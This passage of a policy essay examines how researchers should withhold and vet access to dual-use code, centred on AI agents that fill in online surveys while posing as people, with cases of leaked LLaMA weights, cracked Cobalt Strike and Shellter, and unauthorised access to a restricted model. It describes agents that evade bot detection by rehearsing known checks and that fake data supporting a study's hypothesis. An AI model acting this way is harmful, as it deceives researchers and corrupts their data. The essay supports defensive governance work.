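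Gidney now thinks researchers should publish such results openly. He argues that announcing a secret draws attention to it, and that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. He also argues that criminals and hostile governments can learn from a zero-knowledge proof exactly who knows the secret, and so whom to threaten.

An open contest soon went further. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report that more than 100 participants, working with AI agents, competed to improve a point-addition circuit. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, and by 26 July the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest set a slightly easier task, so the comparison is imperfect, but a version of the circuit adapted to the full attack still used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than either of Google's circuits.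 Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the contest paper and the Google paper that withheld its circuits.

Schrottenloher's work is better evidence for Google's claim than Google's own proof, because anyone can inspect his circuits and they don't depend on the software that Trail of Bits fooled. But this kind of check also ends the secrecy, since outsiders confirm the result by rebuilding what was withheld. If they can do that quickly, withholding it could not have delayed others for long.

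Google's claim was also unusually easy to test this way because it set a precise target. Schrottenloher could confirm that he had matched it by counting his qubits. Someone who rebuilds the part that Westwood withheld has no such target. If Westwood published a completion rate and detection scores, a rebuilt agent would be far more informative, even if it failed.

If a rebuilt agent succeeds, it at least shows that such agents are possible, which matters more to survey researchers than whether Westwood's particular scripts work. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that such agents are possible, because one of the agents built for their study evaded all their tests.

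## Does vetting keep the code in the right hands?

Anyone who wants to test Westwood's own agent, rather than a rebuilt one, needs either the withheld scripts or access to a machine that runs them. An author can check who a stranger is and what they want before giving them either. That protects the public only if the author approves the right people and they keep the code to themselves. Software companies have more experience with both problems than academics do, and much of that experience is discouraging.

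### LLaMA, public within about a week

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that these researchers also got the weights, so they could adapt the models for any purpose. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link led to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that copies spread through several AI communities and that some 4chan users said they were running the model on their own computers.

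Meta could check its applicants, but it could not control the files once researchers had downloaded them. A contract would have helped little after the leak, because the people getting LLaMA from 4chan had never signed one. In a letter to Meta that June, US Senator Hawley (2023) noted that the company had let approved researchers download the model instead of keeping it under central control.

Hosting the model would have prevented this leak, since no outside researcher would have held the weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered their latest models only as hosted services at the time. But with hosting, researchers could not have examined and altered the model themselves, which was much of the reason for sharing it.

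### Cobalt Strike and eleven years of pirated copies

Cobalt Strike lets security teams simulate an attack on their own network. Its owner, Fortra, sells it to customers it has vetted. Criminals have got round the vetting by using cracked copies, with the licence controls disabled. They have done so since the tool's debut in 2012, according to TechTarget.

According to Microsoft, attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's Health Service Executive in 2021, taking over more than 80% of its IT system and forcing an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the types of ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Cobalt Strike may not have been used in all of these attacks, because the figure counts attacks by type of ransomware.

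On 31 March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt the infrastructure behind the attacks. Two years later Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80%, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits much of the progress to an automated system that finds suspicious servers, verifies them and sends takedown notices to the companies hosting them.

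The figure comes from the company that sells the tool, and some criminals may have switched to another one. Still, it suggests that an owner can suppress leaked software to some extent with a court order, Microsoft's help and an automated system for finding copies, none of which an academic would have.

Copy control failed here, but the identity checks didn't obviously fail, because criminals who pirate software never apply for it. Hosting the software instead of distributing copies would have made piracy much harder, but criminals could still have posed as customers, and honest customers would have had to test sensitive networks through someone else's servers.

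### Shellter and the customer who passed the check

Shellter may be the closest comparison to a withheld survey agent, because it too is an evasion tool, which security testers use to get their software past antivirus programs. Its developers sell only to companies that pass what they call a rigorous vetting process. They released Shellter Elite 11.0 on 16 April 2025, and by the end of that month criminals were using it to hide programs that steal passwords and other data, according to SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks*.

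The developers said a company that had recently bought licences had leaked its copy. They told The Hacker News (2025) that their vetting had prevented such incidents since February 2023. If they are right, vetting worked for a little over two years before this leak. It is unclear whether the customer leaked the copy on purpose or failed to protect it, so the case doesn't establish that the identity check let in a criminal.

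The security company Elastic discovered the misuse. It found the same licence dates in samples from different campaigns and inferred that the criminals shared a single copy. Shellter's developers identified the customer only after Elastic published its findings and gave them samples. They complained that Elastic had known for months without telling them. They also said only luck had kept the customer from receiving a new version that was even better at avoiding detection, because its release had been delayed for unrelated personal reasons.

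If Shellter had been a hosted service, its developers could have closed the customer's account. But the product's output is itself dangerous, because a customer submits a program and gets back one that antivirus software may miss. A criminal could have collected many of these programs before anyone noticed.

### What a hosted service still leaks

Hosting has also failed to keep out unauthorised users. In April 2026 a group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used leaked knowledge of the company's past practices to guess the model's location. The group had been using the model regularly, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web.

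The group gained access to the model but didn't get a copy of it, so Anthropic could shut them out once it found how they had got in. That made this leak much easier to contain than LLaMA's. The incident also shows that a custodian has to vet people besides its users. For an academic, those might include research assistants and whoever administers the laboratory's computers.

Whether hosting is safe enough also depends on what users receive. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access to a model is the riskiest arrangement, and that the risk is much lower if users get only a specific product, such as a patch. Providing only the output suits a survey agent better than it suits Shellter. The agent's answers to a researcher's own test questionnaire are nearly harmless, whereas the scripts that produced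 them could be used on someone else's survey.

### How the risk grows with each approval

When users hold their own copies, every approval adds another chance of a leak. If each of n recipients independently has a probability q of leaking the code, the chance that at least one of them does is

λ = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q is 2%, an invented figure that describes fairly careful people. With 10 recipients the chance of a leak is 18%, and with 50 it is 64%. In the earlier two-year example, withholding became the better choice once the chance of a leak exceeded 27.5%, which would happen with the sixteenth recipient.

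Sharing the code with more people can justify more risk, because they also get more good out of it. But the first few users may do most of the useful work, such as measuring the completion rate and testing the main platforms' detection, while each additional user adds as much risk as the first. That is a reason to ask what each new applicant would contribute, even if they are plainly honest. It is also a reason to count people with access rather than agreements, since an agreement with one company may put the code on thirty computers.

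### How AI companies vet their users

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were running vetted-access programmes for cybersecurity. Their ordinary models block many requests that could help an attacker, which also hinders professional network defenders. Approved users face fewer blocks or get a specialised model.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What the company checks | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
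| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals in the lowest of three tiers only | Photo ID or business registration; for offensive work, also evidence of skill and a security programme | Anthropic normally retains data to look for misuse; the higher tiers allow up to 75 or 25 users |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Organisations and adult individuals, in some regions | Identity, purpose and, for individuals, a physical security key | Only systems the user owns or has permission to test; no access for customers |
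| Google's Fairwind | Organisations only | Security history and record of ethical conduct | Internal security teams only; the organisation must track their use |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has the most detailed public rules. Its lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware. The next is for red teams, testers who imitate attackers. The highest is for testing systems like power grids, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government. A small testing firm without a well-known accreditation can still qualify for the red-team tier if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show a recent piece of work. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a decision on a higher one.

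OpenAI requires individuals to pass a government ID check and the kind of identity check that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. It also asks applicants what they want to do, and says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to its specialised model.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria when it restricted an earlier cybersecurity model to selected partners in July.

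Access for biology depends even more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission and a signature from someone with authority to bind the institution. The institution must have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats, and it must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

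OpenAI's specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the lower tier, for everyday work such as reviewing literature and analysing data, has stricter monitoring than the higher one. This makes some sense, because the company has vetted the higher tier's users more closely, but it also means less monitoring of the people with the most capable model.

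Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its biology programme by August, in partnership with the US government. Google DeepMind (2026) offers biology models and agents to trusted partners.

Even with paid staff, these companies make mistakes. In autumn 2026 OpenAI corrected a fault in its identity verification, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but didn't say whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed the check. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked.

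### What a checker can't see

A custodian can verify most of what an applicant says about their identity, job and publications. Anthropic asks for evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough.

None of this shows what the person will do with the tool. Anthropic had trouble working out people's intent even when it could watch them work. In 2026 it cut off a group of researchers who had hidden their location and the purpose of their biology work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which cites the New York Times. Anthropic still didn't know whether they were trying to develop a dangerous pathogen.

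Background checks keep out people who won't give their names, and they give the author someone to hold responsible. For survey fraud, though, they may target the wrong people. A dishonest academic would pass them with the university post and publication record that a criminal gang couldn't easily produce. Such a researcher could find Westwood's agent very useful for fabricating a convincing dataset, because it tended to guess a study's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

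The author can make that kind of misuse harder by checking the project as well as the person, as NTI's framework does for the riskiest tools. If applicants must also publish a result, the author can later check whether they did. A dishonest applicant could still invent a plausible project, but would have to find someone to vouch for it or forge the documents.

### Who gets left out

Established people at well-known institutions are the easiest applicants to verify, so a cautious custodian tends to favour them. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's higher tiers or Google's programme. An independent researcher therefore has fewer options than an employee of a large security firm, even if the independent researcher is more capable.

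Students often have to go through someone senior. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at US universities, and the principal investigator or a designated lead has to apply. Anthropic uses a similar rule for its subsidised laboratory accounts. This gives the company one responsible person to deal with, but a student may be unable to get access if their supervisor isn't interested or is a friend of the author whose result the student doubts.

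Nationality can matter too. In 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, according to DIGIT. The government later lifted the controls. An academic author could have to follow a similar rule, even if they might never think of imposing one themselves.

Little-known institutions have a milder version of the same problem. A custodian in the United States may not recognise a small university abroad or be able to read its website. IBBIS lets applicants from such institutions explain their situation. This is fairer than a fixed list of approved universities, but reviewing the explanations takes time.

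Critics of the author are the most awkward case, because the author has a personal reason to refuse them. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That criterion is sensible for a company with limited capacity, but an author defending a disputed paper could easily use a similar one to decide that a critic's project wasn't beneficial enough.

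OpenAI's support staff won't explain the checks behind a failed identity verification, presumably because the details would help people cheat. If an author adopted the same policy, a rejected critic couldn't tell whether the author was trying to prevent misuse or avoid criticism. Authors already respond more readily to people they know. Publishing the criteria before any requests arrive and giving a reason for each refusal would help. When a critic of the author's work applies, someone else should decide.

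### Requests from companies that sell detection

Companies that detect survey fraud have a strong case for access. One platform that improves its software can protect thousands of surveys, including those of researchers who have never heard of the agent. Refusing all such companies because they profit from detection would keep the tool from some of the people best able to use it for defense.

But these companies have a stake in what they find. A company can advertise that it caught the agent, or keep quiet if it missed it. Firms whose only product is detection benefit if the agent looks frightening, whereas platforms like Prolific would rather it looked harmless. If only one company got the agent, it would also gain an advantage over its competitors, and surveys on the other platforms would be no safer.

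A company that discovers leaked code may not promptly tell the code's developers. Elastic, which sells security software, added protection against the misused Shellter tool for its own customers. According to Shellter, Elastic did not tell the tool's developers for months, and they needed its samples to work out who had leaked the copy. Shellter had an obvious reason to shift the blame, but an author can avoid such a dispute by requiring companies to report any sign of a leak immediately.

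Under Anthropic's rules, a company approved for internal security work needs another approval for each service or product it provides to customers. Anthropic isn't accepting applications for products that let customers give the model instructions. An author could likewise let a company use the agent to test its own detection software, but not build the agent into anything it sells.

Better still, the author could run the agent on the company's test survey and return only the results. The author should offer the same to the company's competitors. The company should agree beforehand to publish the share of agent runs it caught and the share of real people it wrongly flagged. The author should also disclose any payment, because a paid author has a reason to keep the customer happy.

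### The work, and who gets credit for it

Vetting takes a lot of work. Anthropic aims to decide on red-team applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. A professor would have no dedicated staff to vet applicants. If 20 people a year asked for the code and each request took four hours, including checks, letters and the agreement, vetting would take 80 hours a year, or two working weeks. Renewals, questions about what the agreement allows and the occasional suspected leak would add to that.

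The work also continues for as long as the code is restricted. Someone has to store it securely, record who has it and answer requests after the students who built it have left. The Android Malware Genome Project stopped sharing its samples for a similar reason. A hosted version also needs maintenance.

Universities give academics little reason to manage access to their code. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia draws on his experience on promotion and tenure committees. He says it took years to get committees to recognise open-source software as a contribution, and that most still won't see a "managed access release" the same way. He doubts that proposals like NTI's will catch on in academic laboratories, where much of the latest development of biological models happens, especially given the long-term cost of hosting.

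Turner offers experience rather than data, but the incentive he describes is plausible. A committee can count the users and citations that public code attracts, whereas restricted code mostly generates correspondence. Westwood's prize shows that researchers can withhold part of a tool and still be recognized, although the prize was for the study, not for managing access to the scripts. A young researcher without a prize might reasonably decide that publishing everything or sharing nothing is a better use of time.

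An author can recover some of the credit by releasing a template that people can cite and keeping a public list of the studies that used the restricted code. A committee could then count those citations and studies, but they wouldn't compensate the author for the two weeks.

### Controls that one author could copy

A single academic can't reproduce the companies' most intrusive controls and probably shouldn't try. Checking passports and selfies would mean storing sensitive documents that are a target for thieves. Background checks require expertise and money. Monitoring like Anthropic's works only for hosted code.

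Several of the other rules cost almost nothing:

- **Cap the number of users.** The author sets a maximum for each approval, as Anthropic does for its higher tiers.
- **Share the safer parts first.** An applicant who is waiting for the scripts can start with the template and stored answers.
- **Put someone in charge at the other end.** One named person at the recipient's institution looks after the code and reports a suspected leak within 24 hours, as OpenAI requires for biology.
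- **Keep the application true.** The recipient must tell the author if the project, staff or purpose changes.
- **Allow another try.** Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

An author who shares copies should also make each one slightly different and record who received which. If the code then appears on a forum, the author may be able to trace it, much as the licence dates in Shellter pointed to a single copy. A determined recipient could remove the differences, and tracing a leak doesn't reverse it, but the author would know whom to exclude from the next version. The author shouldn't send updates automatically in any case.

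## Who should decide what is withheld?

An author who limits how many people can use the code and marks their copies has already decided which code to restrict. Westwood apparently made that decision himself, and PNAS published the paper on his terms. The journal, a committee of experts, or the government could have made the decision instead, or shared in it.

| Decider | What it knows | What may bias it | What it can enforce |
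|---|---|---|---|
| Author | How the tool works and what each part does | Wants credit and attention, and may want to avoid scrutiny | Can hold back anything before release, but afterwards has only a contract |
| Journal or conference | What the reviewers saw, and how other authors handled similar cases | Wants important papers and a reputation for openness | Can reject, correct or retract a paper, but can't stop the author posting the code elsewhere |
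| Expert committee | How misuse happens in its field, if it has the right members | Gets more blame for a bad approval than for a needless refusal | Only what the author, journal or employer has agreed to accept |
| Government | Intelligence about attackers | Tends to put security ahead of science | Funding conditions, licences and penalties, mostly within its own borders |

Authors know their code best but usually know little about who might misuse it. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme example, in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The planned attack never happened. The scientists who wrote those publications had no way of knowing who was reading them, but an intelligence agency might have known.

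Most universities already have an ethics board, but these boards protect the people who take part in a study. Under US regulations, they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so the later misuse of a published tool is largely outside their job. For instance, a University of Chicago board approved Zhang and colleagues' survey experiment, but that doesn't mean the board considered what to do with the agents' code.

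### When several groups hold the same tool

Leaving the decision to authors works less well when several of them have similar tools, because only one of them has to publish for such a tool to become public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can lead to too much publication even if everyone means well and nobody's judgement is biased.

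Suppose five groups have each built a survey-answering agent, and publishing the complete code would do net harm, with a value of −10 on some scale. The groups estimate that value at −25, −18, −12, −7 and +12. The average of their estimates is exactly right, but the most optimistic group publishes anyway, and the other four can't undo it.

If p is the chance that one group wrongly favours publishing, and N groups judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

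P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each group has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to release the code, and the groups judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 29% for two groups, 50% for four and more than 80% for ten. Bostrom and colleagues get about 16% when the harm is as large as the typical error in a group's estimate (one standard deviation). Real groups read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which probably makes the true figures lower.

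One remedy is for each group to be more cautious than its own estimate suggests. A group that is about to publish while others hold back should consider that it may have made the largest error. In one worked example, a group deciding alone should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, to 1.

The groups could also vote, and the five in the example would have voted four to one against publishing. If they can't talk to each other, perhaps because describing the tool would reveal too much, each can consider how the vote would go. Under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", a group that disagrees with the result follows it but is free to keep arguing.

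It isn't obvious who should get a vote, though. A vote among researchers who have built a fraud tool would leave out some of the most cautious ones, who thought such a tool was too dangerous to build. It would also leave out the survey researchers whose data are at risk.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the serious objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. A reply titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that the historical record doesn't support their principle.

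Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset strong pressure to conform. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so that pressure is weaker and the curse may do more damage.

The unilateralist's curse has already had some effect on survey agents. Westwood withheld his page-filling scripts, but Panda and colleagues published theirs, though their agent is probably less dangerous than his. Commercial agents further weaken the effect of his restraint, and an agreement among academics would not change that.

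### What journals require

A rule that many journals follow can help with the curse, because an author rejected by one journal can't simply take the same material to another. Journal editors tried to create such a rule after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and a group of 32 presented a joint statement in Denver on 15 February 2003. According to Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, they asked journals to set up ways of reviewing security issues and to remove information that would endanger the public. They also wanted papers to keep enough detail for independent verification, which is difficult when that same detail is dangerous.

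The statement was about biological weapons and had no legal force. Nicholas Cozzarelli, then the editor of PNAS, co-wrote it, and the journal's prize that Westwood won is named after him.

PNAS's *Editorial and Journal Policies*, as in force in January 2022, required authors to make data and protocols, "including code and scripts", available to readers on publication. Authors had to disclose any restrictions in detail when they submitted the paper, and those who failed to comply could be banned from publishing there again. The policy did not list acceptable reasons for withholding code. Only the part on datasets invited authors to contact the journal about "special circumstances or privacy concerns".

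The same policy required authors to supply physical materials, such as viruses, to "qualified researchers" on request. PNAS therefore already accepted a simple form of vetting for these materials, while expecting authors to post code where anyone could download it.

Authors and reviewers also had to notify PNAS of potential "dual use research of concern", which the journal would evaluate, with extra reviewers if necessary. The policy didn't define the term, which usually covers threats to health, agriculture, the environment and national security. A tool for faking survey answers doesn't obviously qualify.

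PNAS's editors can evidently make exceptions for other reasons. *With qualitative research, the risks of data sharing can outweigh the rewards* (2026) describes one for a study based on interviews with 99 young men in a Chicago violence-prevention programme, who had talked about violence they had committed and suffered. That exception protected the participants, whereas Westwood's protects third parties. PNAS hasn't published a general rule for such cases that would let the next author know what to expect.

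In 2025 *Science* accepted the arrangement under which IBBIS controls access to the Paraphrase Project's sensitive material, but that decision covered only one biology paper. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that the main grounds on which authors ask for exceptions to code and data sharing are intellectual property, privacy and biosecurity; she did not list fraud among them. Editors often reject requests based on intellectual property. They handle biosecurity case by case, consulting several experts when a case is borderline. "As journals, we don't really have a good general solution," she said.

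The clearest journal rule is a recent one. PLOS Biology's *Code Availability* policy applies to papers submitted from 1 January 2026 and lists "dual use concerns of the code" among the acceptable reasons for a restriction. An author who wants one has to do the following:

1. Ask for the exemption at submission and explain it in both the cover letter and the published data statement.
2. Make the code available to editors and reviewers throughout the review.
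3. Put the code in a controlled-access repository if possible.
4. Otherwise, name a third party, such as an institutional access committee, to handle requests.

An editor has to approve the exemption and may reject the paper if the code is too important to its claims. If the journal learns of a restriction only after publication, it may correct or retract the paper.

Under PLOS Biology's rule, authors can't be the only contact for requests, so Westwood's instruction to "contact the author" wouldn't have been enough. The rule addresses the problem of an author deciding whether a critic may have the code. The journal's wording on dual-use concerns isn't limited to biological weapons and would cover a fraud tool, although a biology journal will rarely receive one. A social science journal could copy the rule almost unchanged.

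Other publishers' policies are mostly about physical harm. Springer's *Dual Use Research of Concern* policy covers information that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, safety or security, crops, animals or the environment. An editor might treat election polling as a security matter, but nothing in that wording suggests that it covers fraud.

Journals also have trouble enforcing their existing rules. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* reports that every *Science* paper in one review had a data availability statement, but only 69% shared data online or in the supplement. Many authors also left out code that readers needed. Editors who don't notice missing code can't ask whether there was a good reason to leave it out.

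### What conferences require

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, is stricter than most journals and requires authors to share their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other materials behind a paper. According to secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*, the conference will reject even an accepted paper if it doesn't comply.

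The rule allows exceptions. USENIX's 2026 call for artifacts lists licensing restrictions, non-disclosure agreements and ethical concerns, and gives unpatched exploits as an example of something that may be too dangerous to share. Authors must still publish everything else. Artifacts must be available during the review, or authors must explain in an appendix why they aren't. A separate committee then evaluates each submitted artifact.

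This comes close to requiring tiered release, because an author can't withhold a whole project just because one component is dangerous. It also suits fraud tools better than the biology rules do, because the exceptions are broad enough to include a script that defeats bot detection, and online fraud researchers already publish at security conferences. But the organisers judge whether a reason is satisfactory, and the call doesn't require a custodian for whatever stays private.

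USENIX also considers harm from the paper itself. For the 2027 conference, it asks reviewers to evaluate the ethics of both the research and its implications, and allows them to reject a paper on ethical grounds. A paper could therefore be rejected because its authors shared too little or because they would release something too harmful.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, leaves more to the author. Its 2025 paper checklist encourages authors to release code but doesn't require it, and reviewers shouldn't reject a paper solely for withholding code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark. Authors who release models or data with a high risk of misuse must describe their safeguards, such as usage rules or restricted access. The checklist's examples of harmful uses include disinformation and fake profiles. A synthetic respondent is more or less a fake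 profile that answers questions, so NeurIPS comes closest to naming this kind of tool, though it only asks authors to discuss the risk.

### RAND's procedure for deciding

These rules cover what authors should do once they have a reason to withhold something, but not how to decide whether the reason is good enough. Atanda and four colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, wrote a procedure with six main steps for making that decision. They designed it for their own biosecurity centre, which produces reports and analysis rather than laboratory work.

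1. **Screen the proposal.** The lead researcher fills in a short form, usually in under 30 minutes. If the project is unlikely to create an information hazard, a single "no" ends this stage. Otherwise the researcher describes the hazard, who could exploit it, how bad the harm might be, how to reduce it, and what good the information could do.
2. **Review it.** The centre's leaders approve the project, ask for changes or stop it. In hard cases they can convene a board that includes outside experts, but the leaders make the decision.
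3. **Look again once work is under way.** Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the researcher completes a longer form with 16 questions. This takes about an hour.
4. **Score the risk.** Four of the questions produce a likelihood score from 1 to 5, and another four produce a consequence score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The researcher averages each set.
5. **Find the risk group.** A five-by-five grid converts the two scores into one of four groups, each with a recommended action. The leaders also weigh the benefits before they decide.
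6. **Repeat the assessment before publication.** The researcher fills in both forms again to catch hazards that nobody expected.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish it without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them |
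| Critical | Don't do the research |

In an example from Atanda and colleagues, a study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls in the intermediate group. Those scores would be reasonable for the page-filling layer of a survey agent. A likelihood of 3 means roughly an even chance. Some people would probably try to misuse the scripts, but code alone may not get them far. The agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught cost $6.23 to run per survey, while each survey paid $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for people. A consequence of 2 seems right for corrupted studies and wasted research money, although an attack on polls shortly before an election might deserve a 3.

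For an intermediate risk, RAND's procedure recommends publishing without the hazardous parts, which is roughly what Westwood did. But if he had applied the procedure to the whole project, he might also have withheld the prompt and the answer-generating code. Other researchers need those to check his main results, so it makes more sense to score each component separately.

Hazards can turn up in unexpected places. The designer of the agent that escaped detection knew exactly which tests it would face and could practise on them, while the agents whose designers lacked that knowledge all failed. A list of the checks a platform uses may therefore help a fraudster more than a script does. Zhang and colleagues included their study materials in the paper's appendix, so others can reuse the tests, and they advise researchers to keep varying the tests.

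The scale is a poor fit for fraud. It has to cover harms as large as pandemics, so most fraud tools would score 1 or 2 for consequence, and the grid would hardly distinguish a survey agent from a program that empties bank accounts. A committee reviewing fraud tools would need its own scale, perhaps based on money lost, number of victims and how long the damage lasts.

Atanda and colleagues warn that such grids also give the same likelihood score to chances of 0.01% and 1%, although the second is a hundred times the first. This matters for unlikely catastrophes, for which they recommend calculating the expected harm directly, but less for survey fraud, which is neither very unlikely nor catastrophic.

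The timing is probably the best part of the procedure to copy, because a team that fills in a form at the proposal stage could decide to keep the dangerous code in a separate file, or never write it. But the reviewers either work for the researcher's organisation or are invited by it, so outsiders have to trust that the organisation will sometimes say no to its own staff.

### US policy on dual-use research

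US government policy in this area is about biology. The main document was an oversight policy for dual-use research, issued on 6 May 2024, that covered two categories of work. Category 1 was work with listed pathogens and toxins that could reasonably be expected to have certain dangerous results, such as making a disease spread more easily or a vaccine fail. Category 2 was work that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

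An executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, required the White House's science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. It also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful, until the new policy was ready. The proceedings of the National Academies workshop, published later in 2025, describe the 2024 policy as rescinded. A researcher with a federal grant for work on dangerous pathogens should therefore ask the funder which rules apply instead of relying on the 2024 text.

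None of this affects someone who writes a survey-fraud tool, because the 2024 policy covered pathogens and toxins, and the order meant to replace it also concerns biological research. Atanda and colleagues note that even within biology, the review process applied only to federally funded research. They cite the government's own advisory board, which found that earlier policies caught only a small fraction of the relevant work.

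That board might have been a model for an expert committee that authors could call on. The government originally meant it to give technical help with difficult cases but has rarely consulted it, and the board stopped offering such help after the H5N1 dispute.

Government control can also hold back research that would protect people. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that scientists know too little about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows, partly because research on it has been so hard. She added that restrictions in the United States wouldn't stop people elsewhere from doing the same work.

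In some cases a government should still decide what is withheld. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to consult one about weaknesses in deployed cryptography, because it could warn the operators of sensitive networks. But a political scientist with a survey bot has no obvious agency to consult.

### Export controls and restricted sharing

The US Export Administration Regulations apply to software of every kind, and they can apply to authors who restrict their code for good reasons. They control the export of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Sending code abroad is an export, and so is showing source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Boston University's *Biological Research and Export Controls* notes that people with green cards, asylum or refugee status don't count as foreign nationals for this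 purpose.

Most academics never have to think about this, because the regulations exclude two kinds of software:

- **Published software.** This is software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough for most programs.
- **Software from fundamental research.** The researchers must intend to publish it and be free to do so. Fundamental research is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

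A research-purpose agreement forbids passing the code on, so code shared under one isn't published. If the author never intends to publish it, the exclusion for fundamental research probably doesn't apply either. Whatever happens to Westwood's submission scripts doesn't affect the rest of his project, because the paper, prompt and public code are published.

Software that loses the exclusion doesn't necessarily need a licence. The next step is to check whether it is on the Commerce Control List of items that need special control. Ordinary software for filling in web forms probably isn't. Unlisted software can go to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed destinations or to people and organisations the government has barred. Hacking tools need more care, because the list includes some software for delivering or controlling programs that break into computers.

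The recipient can have the same problem. Boston University gives the example of a company that lends a university proprietary technology under a non-disclosure agreement. If the technology is subject to the regulations, the university may need a licence before a foreign student can see it. A laboratory that signs an agreement to receive a withheld fraud tool could also need a licence before showing it to one of its own foreign students.

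An American author may find it legally simpler to give the code to the whole world than to one vetted colleague in another country. This makes vetting harder, though it is a poor reason to publish something dangerous. Boston University tells its staff to contact the export control officer whenever they accept restrictions on publication or on foreign nationals. Authors at other institutions should do the same before signing an agreement, since the officer's advice may affect who can apply for the code and where it can be sent. Other countries have their own export rules.

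### Sharing the decision without adding vetoes

Each decider has something the others lack, but requiring approval from all four would let the most pessimistic one decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If sharing a tool with vetted researchers would do good, and each of the four deciders independently has a 16% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 50% chance that at least one blocks it. That is the same as the chance that one of four groups would wrongly publish.

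It would be better to split the decision into separate questions and give each to a different party. The author is best placed to divide the project into parts and explain what each one does. The journal can decide whether the public parts support the paper's claims, and ask the author to drop any claim that nobody outside the project can check. A committee or custodian independent of the author can decide who gets the restricted parts. The government needs a say only when misuse could kill people or threaten national security, or when the law requires a licence.

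Survey research has no committee to make these decisions. IBBIS fills that role for the Paraphrase Project, but it specialises in biology and has no obvious reason to take on survey bots. A professional association of pollsters or a university data archive could do the job. The committee should include someone who runs surveys and someone who understands fraud. Employees of survey platforms could advise, but they shouldn't vote on requests from their competitors or critics.
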